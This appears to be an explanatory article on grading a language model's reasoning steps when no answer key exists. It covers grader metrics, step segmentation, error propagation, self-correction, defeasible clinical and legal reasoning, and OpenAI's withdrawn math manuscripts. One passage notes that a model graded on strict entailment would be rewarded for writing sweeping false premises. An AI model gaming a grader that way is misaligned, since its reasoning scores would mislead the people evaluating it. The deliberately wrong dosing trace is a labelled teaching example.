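# Grading the steps of a model's reasoning when the final answer cannot be checked

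## Why steps are graded when there is no answer to check

In step grading, a grader reads an AI system's written reasoning one step at a time and decides whether each step follows from what came before. Researchers developed the method on school and competition mathematics, where every problem has a known answer, but it matters most for questions without one.

Language models are programs that, after training on a large amount of text, produce new text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Most current models write out intermediate work, called a chain of thought or a trace, before they commit to an answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain why this helps in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't solve a problem that needs more computation than that within a single token. If it writes down a partial result,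 it can read the result back and continue from there, as many times as the problem requires. People can also inspect the trace. Nwadike and colleagues treat its faithfulness (whether it reflects what really produced the answer) as a separate target from its validity (whether each step follows from its premises).

In an algebra problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. In the trace, the numerator is x and the denominator is 3x − 7, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7), which expands to 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14. Each line is a step. An outcome label applies to the whole trace and depends on whether the final 14 matches the answer key. A step label is a verdict on one line. The human raters in this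 study could mark a line positive, negative or neutral, with neutral used for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful.

A solution can contain wrong steps and still get a "correct" outcome label. Suppose the trace had expanded the bracket wrongly, to 5x = 6x + 14, and had then dropped a minus sign to reach x = 14. The two errors cancel, so the outcome label is still "correct". Lightman and colleagues call such solutions false positives and note that automatic answer-checking misgrades them. A model can also reach the right answer with hardly any reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about a man who wants to go "where the people were", where word association is enough to pick the answer, "populated areas". Step labels therefore add information even when there is an answer key.

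Step grades come from three kinds of grader. Human raters are the oldest kind and the most expensive. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, or about eleven per solution. A language model can grade steps far more cheaply when given the problem, the trace and marking instructions, but it may miss the same kinds of errors as the model it is grading. A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained on step labels to score each step.

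Lightman and colleagues asked their raters to stop at the first incorrect step because, without an answer key, judging a solution and finding its first mistake are the same task. A rater with a key can reject a bad solution by checking its last line, but a rater without one has to read until they find a mistake. Most problems in their dataset did have easily checked answers, but the researchers expected that to change in more complex domains. A single mistake is enough to reject a solution, whereas a rater can accept one only after reading every step properly. This approach also assumes that an argument with no mistaken step succeeds, which is reasonable for school algebra but much less so for a legal brief.

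### Why the answer key may be missing

Some questions have no agreed answer. Suppose a model advises a hospital on whether the last intensive-care bed should go to the younger of two patients. Informed people will disagree about the conclusion, and no later event will settle it. They may still agree that one step misstates the survival figures, or that another assumes younger patients deserve priority, which the argument needed to establish. Grading the steps can expose bad arguments on either side, but two traces with opposite conclusions may both pass.

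The answer to a forecasting question often comes too late to be useful. An investor who asks in 2026 whether a drug will be approved by 2031 has to decide before the answer is known. Long research and engineering projects have the same problem because a flaw in the initial assumptions may surface only after years of work. The eventual outcomes can be used to check the graders, but each one is weak evidence. Even when a forecaster reasons well and gives an event a 70% chance, it will fail to happen three times in ten, so it takes many resolved forecasts to learn whether traces with better step grades lead to more accurate forecasts.

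Someone who asks for a proof wants the argument itself. They already have the statement and often strongly believe it is true, so a bare "yes" from the model would be worth little. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempt at ten research-level problems set by specialists, and contrasts them with short-answer mathematics because they require complete arguments, which are hard to verify without expert review.

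Practical tasks often mix these situations. A diagnosis may have a definite answer that only a later biopsy reveals, while the decision to treat depends partly on what the patient values. A court's ruling eventually gives a legal argument an outcome, but lawyers go on disputing whether the court was right.

### The withdrawn OpenAI manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written by an unreleased internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every inference. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42% and the number of problems given to the model at about 4,000.

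The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, according to its notice as relayed in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). This local mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction that two dependent papers used. A grader who read only one of the dependent papers might have found every inference in it valid and still passed a failed result, because the error was in another manuscript. Other results in the release carry the same risk. The 62-page proof on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers (which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions) depends on two other results from the same batch, which Leech and colleagues listed as unconfirmed on October 10.

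OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and a fix for one outdated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). With the three withdrawals, that makes 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This figure is not an error rate, because it counts only the problems people had noticed by then.

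Accounts differ on who noticed the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found them in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which draws on Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the sign error. Either OpenAI's checks caught the error a day late, or they missed something that a careful reader could see.

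People disagree about how many errors remain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), points out that the three withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs, and argues that the model's own checking must be rather good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have. But that inference depends on how much of the work experts have read, and they had read little. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts close to his field and, Infobae reported, thought seven of them relevant and found only one with formal verification. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that even going through the summaries was overwhelming. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae links that worry to the papers without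 a Lean check, which make up more than half the total. Step grading would have to work on these papers, which are long arguments in prose with too few experts to read them.

### Why proofs serve as the testbed

To measure how good a grader is, we have to compare its grades with the truth, but in most fields the best available substitute for the truth is someone else's opinion. If a language model's grade for a step in a diagnosis differs from a physician's, the difference alone does not show which grade is wrong. In mathematics, however, someone can translate the argument into Lean, a proof checker that accepts it only if every inference follows from the axioms and earlier theorems.

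Formal proof can greatly reduce how much a reader has to check. One paper in OpenAI's release proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The proof runs to 199 pages of prose. Leech and colleagues note that the theorem's formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's mathematical library. A mathematician who is satisfied that those nine lines express the theorem can know that it holds without reading the 199 pages.

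Still, Lean's label applies only to the formal proof. Whoever translates a prose proof into Lean may fill a gap along the way, so the prose can contain a faulty step even when the formal version passes. A correct argument may lack a formal proof because nobody has written one. The formal statement also has to match the original question, and Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of October 10, nobody had confirmed this for the release's formalized problems. Experts therefore still have to label the individual sentences of a prose proof, but they can fall back on computer checking for firm labels on theorems, which isn't possible in medicine or law.

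Proofs are also a favourable case for grading steps because each step is meant to follow with certainty. Most steps in a diagnosis or a legal opinion are meant only to make a conclusion reasonable, so a grader that does well on proofs may do worse on these.

### How to measure a grader

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of steps on which two sets of labels match. It is usually called accuracy when one set is the reference. This measure is misleading whenever one label is more common than the other. If 580 of 1,000 steps are correct, a grader that passes every step without reading any of them has an accuracy of 58%.

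The remedy is to look at correct and incorrect steps separately. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct steps that the grader passes, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. A low true negative rate is the mark of over-acceptance, the tendency to let bad steps through. Two measures combine the rates:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

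Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR). It stays close to the lower of the two, so a grader cannot make up for missing errors by passing correct steps. The grader that passes everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so its balanced F1 is 0. Ordinary F1, which many machine-learning papers report, combines TPR with the share of passed steps that are correct, and would give the same useless grader 0.73. Some benchmarks apply the balanced formula to whole traces, combining the share of flawed traces in which the grader finds the first error with the share of clean traces that it passes.

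The table compares four invented graders on the same 1,000 steps.

| Grader | TPR | TNR | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | 0% | 58% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Lenient | 96% | 48% | 76% | 72% | 64% | 0.47 |
| Stricter | 80% | 70% | 76% | 75% | 75% | 0.50 |

The lenient and stricter graders have the same raw accuracy, but the lenient one passes 219 of the 420 incorrect steps and the stricter one passes 126. That difference matters to anyone who plans to act on the steps that pass.

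The last column covers measures that correct for chance. Researchers use these mostly to compare human raters with each other, when neither set of labels can be treated as the truth. Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned passes and rejections at random, at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Krippendorff's alpha has the same aim but is calculated from disagreement, as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle any number of raters, missing labels, and scales on which "neutral" lies between "correct" and "incorrect".

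Chance correction matters most when errors are rare. Suppose two raters grade the same 100 steps. Both pass 90 of them, and each rejects five that the other passes, so they never agree on where an error lies. Their raw agreement is still 90%. But each passes 95% of steps, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, and kappa is slightly below zero.

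## What counts as a step and what makes it valid

Agreement figures are meaningful only if both raters grade the same steps, so someone first has to decide where each step begins and ends. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line. Many researchers instead split the text at every sentence or blank line, according to Lee and Hockenmaier's survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025). The number of steps then depends on how a model lays out its text, so the same reasoning may count as four steps from one model and twelve from another.

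A language model can also divide the reasoning into steps. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) removed all line breaks from long traces and had a model divide the text again, keeping closely related sentences together. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models mark off their own steps while writing olympiad proofs, then discarded responses that consisted of a few long, dense steps.

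A step that combines several inferences can hide an invalid one. For example, in the single step "n is odd, so n² − 1 is a multiple of 8, and therefore of 24", the first inference is correct but the second is false, since n = 3 gives 8, which is not a multiple of 24. One label for the whole step can't show which inference failed, and a hurried grader who recognises the first may pass both. Steps that are too small can lack context. A grader who sees only "so it is a multiple of 8" doesn't know what "it" is or that n is odd.

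How a solution is cut into steps also affects any score that combines them. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the PRM's probabilities that each step was correct. A solution in four steps, each with a probability of 95%, scores 0.81. The same solution in twelve steps scores 0.54 if each still gets 95%. A well-calibrated PRM would be more confident about smaller steps, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

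Yang and colleagues compared splitting traces at blank lines with splitting them at words such as "reconsider", using problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition. Four PRMs each picked the best of ten solutions to each problem. The splitting method changed no PRM's success rate by more than 3.3 percentage points, or one problem in thirty. The test measured only which solution each PRM ranked first, so the labels on individual steps may have changed much more. Step-by-step grading also does not always improve the verdict on a whole proof. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had a model split proofs into steps, judge each one separately and combine the results, and found no improvement.

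### Which premises a step may use

A step is valid if it follows from its premises, which can come from the question, the earlier steps or the background knowledge the reader is expected to have. In the strict sense, a step is valid if it cannot be false while everything in these three sources is true.

Most steps need only a few of the earlier ones. Step 20 of a long trace, for example, might depend only on steps 3 and 11. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to check the step, but would not be if any member were removed. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses a similar procedure and counts the question as step 0, so that a step can depend on it directly.

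Mukherjee and colleagues had language models find the premises of each step and then judge the step's logic using only those premises. This made error identification 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate. Missing a premise does more harm than including an unnecessary one, because it can make a valid step look unsupported. On school and competition problems, even openly available models found about 90% of the premises. The definition covers only what is written in the trace, so the grader still has to decide what belongs in B.

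The strict definition also lets through steps that no reader would accept. "Seventeen is prime, so there are infinitely many primes" passes because its conclusion cannot be false, even though the premise does nothing to establish it. In practice, graders therefore need to check whether the intended reader could get from the premises to the conclusion by inferences they recognise. Some metrics in Lee and Hockenmaier's survey are looser than the strict definition and pass any step that doesn't contradict the earlier ones, so they would accept "Anna is a lawyer, so Anna is tall."

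Later steps can influence a grade too, if the grader has read them. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had language models grade each step after seeing only the question and the earlier steps, so that hindsight wouldn't affect the grade. On competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy against human correctness labels was 92% with this method and 82% when it saw the whole trace. Part of the gain may come from considering one step at a time. On the same problems, hiding the later steps made almost no difference for the other two qualities graded, relevance and coherence.

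### Validity, truth, grounding, relevance and progress

A statement can be true without following from its premises. "Some doctors smoke and Dr Lee is a doctor, so Dr Lee smokes" is invalid even if Dr Lee does smoke.

A step can also be valid when its premise is false. Suppose a model misreads a two-year limit for bringing a lawsuit as three years, and concludes that a claim filed after four years is too late. The inference is valid but unsound, and the conclusion is still true because four years is too late under either limit. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) grades premises and conclusions separately. It classifies faulty premises as misinterpreted, invented or irrelevant, and has a separate category for a "correct conclusion from false premises".

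A step is grounded if it agrees with the material supplied in the question. Lee and Hockenmaier use the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965 as an example. If the question gives the year as 1955, the step is ungrounded. If earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid. A grounded step can still be false, as when a summary copies the wrong blood type from a hospital record.

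Do and colleagues call a step relevant if it is based on the question and addresses a necessary part of the solution. In a dispute over who pays for a tenant's broken window, a correct calculation of the annual rent is valid but irrelevant.

A relevant step may still make no progress. In the Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 5, 6 and 7. Lee and Hockenmaier give one solution, which is 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. A player who starts with 5 × 7 = 35 has made a legal and correct move, but cannot reach 24 from 35, 6 and 4. Conversely, an invalid step can lead to the right answer, as when two algebra errors cancel out.

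"Coherence" has two meanings in this literature. For Do and colleagues, a coherent step follows logically from the preceding ones. This resembles validity but is looser in practice, since a solution could contain an incorrect step and still count as coherent throughout. For Lee and Hockenmaier, a step is coherent if everything it depends on has already appeared. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing earlier explains the 42. Deleting a line from a correct derivation can make the next line incoherent but leave it valid, because a reader could still work it out.

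Do and colleagues had six specialists in mathematics education label the relevance and coherence of the steps in 200 solutions. Among flawed solutions to grade-school problems, 52% of those with only relevant and coherent steps reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the rest. This suggests that relevance and coherence labels capture something that correctness labels miss, but the comparison covers only about fifty solutions.

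### What an error does to the steps after it

In PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues built, a step's label reflects both its validity and its progress towards the solution. The raters' instructions define a neutral step as one that is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress. Every other step is negative, so a correct step can be negative if its computation is too hard to check. The paper's main text instead treats neutral as a class for ambiguous steps. Early in the project, raters could write their own steps when all the model's suggestions were negative. The resulting solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress.

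Raters later stopped at the first negative step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, also use only the position of the first error, because it may be unclear what "correct" means for later steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the question by labelling prefixes (everything from the start of the trace up to a given step). If a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too.

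Pandit and colleagues labelled every step and marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier error. In an example from their instructions, the first step claims 1 + 1 = 3 and the second adds 5 to get 8. Both are marked wrong, although 3 + 5 is 8. The rule follows competitions in which only an entirely correct solution earns full marks. Many school examiners instead give credit for correct work on a wrong earlier result, a practice known as "error carried forward". Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish native errors, which are mistakes in the step itself, from accumulation errors, which are valid steps with at least one incorrect premise.

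Consider a child who weighs 20 kg and needs 15 mg of a medicine per kilogram in each dose, four times a day for five days. The syrup contains 50 mg per ml. The question asks how many millilitres are in a dose and how many doses the course requires. A model writes:

1. The child weighs 20 kg, which is 20,000 g.
2. Each dose is 20 × 15 = 200 mg.
3. At 50 mg per ml, 200 mg is 4 ml.
4. Four doses a day for five days makes 20 doses.

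Step 2 should give 300 mg, which makes the correct dose 6 ml. Step 1 is true but unhelpful, and step 4 doesn't depend on the mistake.

| Labelling rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | neutral | negative | no label | no label |
| Prefix labels | no error | error | error | error |
| Hard2Verify | correct | incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| Error carried forward | correct | incorrect | correct | correct |
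| Native and accumulation errors | correct | native error | accumulation error | correct |

Every rule flags a mistake somewhere in the trace, but the rules differ in which parts they mark as usable. Error carried forward suits a teacher who wants to know whether a student can convert milligrams to millilitres. It would be dangerous for a nurse who took the pass on step 3 as approval of a 4 ml dose. Prefix labels avoid that danger but give no credit for the correct count of 20 doses. Separating native errors from accumulation errors preserves the most information, provided the grader has identified the premises correctly.

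These differences also affect how good a grader appears to be. A grader that carries errors forward would disagree with Hard2Verify's label on step 3, even though both agree that 200 mg is the mistake and that 200 divided by 50 is 4. Comparing scores across benchmarks with different labelling rules can therefore be misleading.

In longer arguments, people and models may disagree about how far an error spreads. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that applied Hall's theorem, a result about when everyone in one group can be matched with a different member of another, to a graph linking people to individual cupcakes. This was the wrong graph for the problem. A model that added up credit for each part of the proof missed the consequence of this error, whereas the argument for a score of zero was that applying a valid theorem to a broken graph earned nothing. *QEDBENCH*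 (2026) found the same problem in model graders of university-level proofs, which could identify a fatal error and still award generous partial credit, as if the proof were a "bag of valid mathematical statements".

### Errors and gaps

Some steps fail because they are false, and others because the argument for them is incomplete. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, wrote separate grading instructions for the two cases. In their system, a language model drafts, checks and revises a proof. The first case, a critical error, breaks the chain of reasoning through a factual mistake, such as 2 + 3 = 6, or a fallacy, such as claiming that A > B and C > D imply A − C > B − D. That claim fails for 5 > 4 and 10 > 1, since 5 − 10 is less than 4 − 1. After a critical error, the grader skips everything that depends on it but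 still checks independent parts, such as another case of the proof.

A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be correct but whose argument is incomplete. The grader records the gap, assumes the conclusion is true and continues. Later steps can therefore pass while relying on an unproven conclusion, and their grades hold only if someone can fill the gap. Huang and Yang note that a major gap invalidates the whole proof if nobody can repair it, while a minor one may only mean that the argument is concise.

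Telling a gap from an error requires knowing whether the missing argument exists. If a proof states a false general claim without support, no added detail can justify the claim. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its model grader often treated such claims as "missing justification" and gave partial credit, even though the entire method had failed. In a legal or medical argument, experts may disagree about whether the missing support exists, and so about whether the problem is a gap or an error.

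How large a gap a step may leave depends on B, the reader's background knowledge. "n is odd, so n² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8" is enough for a number theorist. A student may need to see that n = 2k + 1 gives n² = 4k(k + 1) + 1, and that k(k + 1) is always even. A kidney specialist may likewise accept "the potassium is dangerously high, so give calcium first", while a student needs to know that high potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm and that calcium protects against this.

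Even very basic steps cause disagreement. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a set of science explanations that includes the statement that a part of something is present in that thing. One group of researchers marked this statement as necessary and another marked it as unnecessary. *QEDBENCH* describes a larger omission, where proofs did not state that a graph was connected (all in one piece), although the argument required it, and the expert gave them half marks.

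Grading instructions often define how much a step may leave out by describing an imagined reader. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a strict prompt that tells the grader to pretend to know little mathematics and not to fill any gaps. Pandit and colleagues told their human raters that if a proof claimed a second case followed "by a similar argument", they had to check whether it really did. A correct but abbreviated proof could pass under their rule and fail under the strict prompt.

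Mahdavi and colleagues measured how much such instructions matter by giving one language model different prompts for grading the same 204 competition proofs. With a general-purpose prompt, the model passed nearly all the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it passed were correct. With Huang and Yang's stricter prompt, that share rose to 58%, but the model wrongly rejected 13% of the correct proofs. Huang and Yang had noticed that their own system was also sometimes too strict, reporting gaps that a mathematician would consider trivial.

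Raters also have no line to mark when a proof omits something. When a proof left out a whole case, Pandit and colleagues had raters fail the final step, which claims that the proof is complete. If the case was missing from an intermediate result, the raters failed the step that stated the result and every later step that relied on it.

### Steps that the model takes back

Recent models often write long traces in which they try an idea, find a mistake and start again. In an eleven-step example from Yang and colleagues, the question is which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. At step 5 the model divides 4 by 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6 for a runner named Briana. It then ranks the runners using the wrong figure in steps 6 and 7. At step 8 it rechecks the calculation but divides 2.5 by 4, so it gets 0.625 again. At step 9 it identifies 0.625 as wrong, corrects it and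 puts Briana second. The last two steps confirm this answer, which is correct.

A rater who stops at the first error never sees the correction, and a rule that fails any trace containing an error rejects the trace even if its final argument is correct. Yang and colleagues add two rules: a step that builds on an error is wrong ("error propagation"), but a step that corrects the error or starts a new, error-free approach is correct ("error cessation"). Under these rules, steps 5 to 8 fail and the other seven pass.

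Existing PRMs handled such traces poorly. Yang and colleagues tested them on two groups of solutions that reached the right answer, one without errors and one with an error that was later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the first group and 88% of the second. Math-Shepherd, another PRM, accepted 79% and 27%. A PRM trained to look for the first error can be expected to score a self-corrected solution low, so these drops aren't purely failures of judgement.

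Their own PRM, trained with the new rules, scored 0.83 on step-level F1, compared with 0.77 for the best of the others. OpenAI's o1 model supplied its training labels and also helped to label the test, which may have favoured their PRM. When labelling, o1 saw the correct answer to each problem and had to mark the final step wrong if it didn't match. Without an answer key, the grader has to work out whether a change of mind is a correction or a new mistake.

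Retractions can also mislead automatic labelling. Some researchers have a model continue from a step many times, and treat the step as correct if the continuations reach the known answer. A wrong step can pass this test if the model corrects it later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to remove these cases by having a language model check whether a later step explicitly revises or rejects the one being labelled. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that existing metrics may make the opposite mistake by giving "Wait, this reasoning is not correct" a low score, because it contradicts what came before and seems to contribute nothing to the answer.

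A retraction can be understood as removing a claim from the premises available to later steps. In the medicine example, suppose the model adds, "Wait, 20 × 15 is 300, not 200." This retracts the 200 mg, and the 4 ml in step 3 must be retracted too because it was calculated from that figure. If the trace goes on to calculate 6 ml, the final argument no longer depends on the error. If it still ends with 4 ml, the model has corrected the multiplication but kept an answer that depends on the error.

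The grader also needs evidence that the model withdrew the claim. In the cupcake proof, an argument for a grade of 6 relied on the student having "implicitly" corrected the faulty graph midway, but nothing in the proof supported that reading.

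## Steps that support a conclusion without proving it

A reasoner may also have to take back a step that contained no mistake. Someone who learns that a group of people are performing on a stage can reasonably conclude that they have an audience, then drop that conclusion on learning that they are at a rehearsal. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) gives this as an example of defeasible reasoning, in which new evidence can weaken or overturn a conclusion. Most reasoning in medicine, law, science and ethics is defeasible.

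The premises of a defeasible step support its conclusion by making it reasonable to accept, but they do not guarantee it. Further premises can remove this support, though they can never make a valid step invalid. The right grade for a defeasible step therefore depends on what the grader knows, and two careful graders may disagree only because one knows a relevant fact that the other doesn't.

### Why strict entailment would fail good steps

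Physicians usually diagnose by inference to the best explanation, or abduction. They settle on the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the patient's findings. A patient with crushing chest pain and a raised level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, may well be having a heart attack. But inflammation of the heart can also cause both findings, so they don't entail a heart attack, and a grader who required entailment would fail the step.

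The same grader would have failed one of the best-known inferences in astronomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes how Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted for a solar system of seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each inferred an eighth planet, and astronomers soon found Neptune. But Newton's theory could have been wrong instead. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but that planet did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

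An explanation can also be the best one considered and still be poor. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called this choosing "the best of a bad lot". Suppose a model compares three diagnoses and correctly shows that the second fits best, but the patient has a disease that the model never mentioned. Every comparison in the trace is right, so a grader can find the problem only by thinking of the missing diagnosis.

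Inferences from incomplete evidence fail the entailment test for a simpler reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Louise, a Flemish college student. If 96% of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, it is reasonable to conclude that she does too, but she may belong to the other 4%. The step is good if it says that Louise probably speaks both languages, but it overstates the evidence if it says that she must.

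Legal arguments often rest on precedent, an earlier court decision that later courts have to follow when the facts are the same in all relevant respects. Deciding which respects are relevant takes judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* discusses a case in which someone fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. Whether that decision helps a person injured by contaminated face cream depends on whether it concerned drinks, consumable goods or anything that can injure people if made carelessly, which the court may not have specified.

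Even when a precedent clearly covers a new case, a court may "distinguish" it by pointing to a further fact. Suppose a court has ruled that a person who receives trust property as a gift must return it if the trustee had no right to give it away. If the recipient in a later case has already used the property as security for a loan, the court may let her keep it. The step "She paid nothing, so she must return it" was well supported until the court learned of the loan.

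Adding a premise can always make such a step valid, but the premise needed here, "everyone with these two findings is having a heart attack", is false. A model graded on strict entailment would be rewarded for writing sweeping premises like this, which would raise its validity scores but make its reasoning worse.

### What graders can ask instead

The least demanding alternative is to ask whether evidence makes a conclusion more or less likely. Rudinger and colleagues built a dataset around this question in 2020. Each item has a premise, a conclusion that the premise neither entails nor contradicts, and a new sentence that a grader labels as a strengthener or a weakener. These labels give the direction of the support but not its strength. For example, a cough makes lung cancer more likely, but it is far too weak as evidence to conclude that someone has lung cancer.

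A grader can instead estimate how probable the premises make the conclusion. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Sarah puts on her running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk as the sun sets. A model might give a score of 0.85 to the conclusion that she is going for an evening run. Someone still has to decide what score is high enough, which depends on what is at stake. A probability of 0.85 is enough for guessing Sarah's plans, but ruling out a heart attack requires a much higher one.

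Professions set that threshold through their own standards. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, wrote a set of marking criteria for the reasoning that a model puts into its answer about a patient. Their item on validity does not require strict entailment. It asks whether each inference is "clinically defensible given the evidence available at that point". The rater then gives the whole response one score from 1 to 5:

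| Score | Quality of the inferences |
|---|---|
| 1 | A fundamental error or contradiction invalidates the conclusion or could lead to harm |
| 2 | Several inferences lack support, and important conclusions don't follow adequately |
| 3 | One or two inferences are questionable but don't change the main conclusion |
| 4 | The evidence supports every clinically important inference |
| 5 | As for 4, with the link to the evidence made explicit and competing interpretations compared where necessary |

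The words "at that point" rule out grading with hindsight. Suppose a patient has a headache on Monday and a scan on Wednesday shows a bleed. A rater marking Monday's reasoning must use only Monday's evidence, and may not deduct marks merely because the model ranked a bleed second. Do and colleagues hid the later steps of a trace from their graders for a similar reason.

That rule alone would not penalize a model for failing to ask questions, since it can reason correctly from the few facts it has. Jiang and colleagues therefore score information-seeking separately. If the model could have asked whether the patient takes blood thinners, and the decision depended on the answer, failing to ask limits that score to 2. Another item covers how the model revises its judgment when new evidence arrives. The model should revise in the right direction and by a suitable amount, without counting related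 findings twice.

The rubric includes a key for each case so that raters don't have to decide alone what "defensible" means. Clinicians write the key before anyone sees the model's response. It lists the acceptable diagnoses, the dangerous ones that the model must not miss, and any errors that threaten the patient's safety. A safety error gets a separate flag that good marks elsewhere can't cancel. Nobody has yet tested whether raters who use the rubric agree, or whether high scores correlate with good clinical reasoning.

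### Checking support one link at a time

Clinical keys take time to write, and many questions will never have one. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, tried to grade traces without any key by checking whether each claim has support in the case description or the rest of the trace. Their method has five stages:

1. A program splits the trace into segments at punctuation marks. The case description counts as segment 1.
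2. A language model looks at one or two earlier segments and a later one. Without seeing anything else, it decides whether the earlier text establishes the later claim ("entailment"), makes it plausible ("implied"), gives it too little support ("neutral") or conflicts with it ("contradiction").
3. The program discards the neutral links and some of the implied ones. An implied link survives only if its nearest premise is one or two segments before the claim. Links labelled as entailment can be any length.
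4. The program works backwards from each segment to the case description. A segment may have several possible sets of premises, and one good set is enough. But every premise in that set must itself trace back to the case.
5. A segment is "supported" if the search succeeds. It is "unsupported" if it has possible premises but none of the sets traces back fully, and an "orphan" if it has no usable premises at all. Contradicted segments also fail.

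One of their cases concerns a patient who had recovered from testicular pain. He had a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urethral opening. The model recommended reassuring him and doing no further imaging. A physician marked the imaging recommendation wrong because the patient needed a yearly ultrasound to track the size of the testis. The method rejected both recommendations as unsupported. The advice to reassure him, for example, relied partly on an orphan, the earlier claim that an emergency was unlikely. Yet the physicians had marked that claim correct, since the patient had no fever or sudden severe pain.

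Kohli and colleagues tested the method on 40 real cases in paediatric urology. A small language model wrote the traces, and a senior and a junior physician labelled 160 of the 305 segments correct, 74 incorrect and 71 uncertain. The uncertain segments, which included vague or only partly true claims, counted as failures. Four language models graded the segments directly, then labelled the links. The balanced accuracies in this table are calculated from the published true positive and true negative rates.

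| Model | Balanced F1, direct | Balanced F1, by links | Balanced accuracy, direct | Balanced accuracy, by links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

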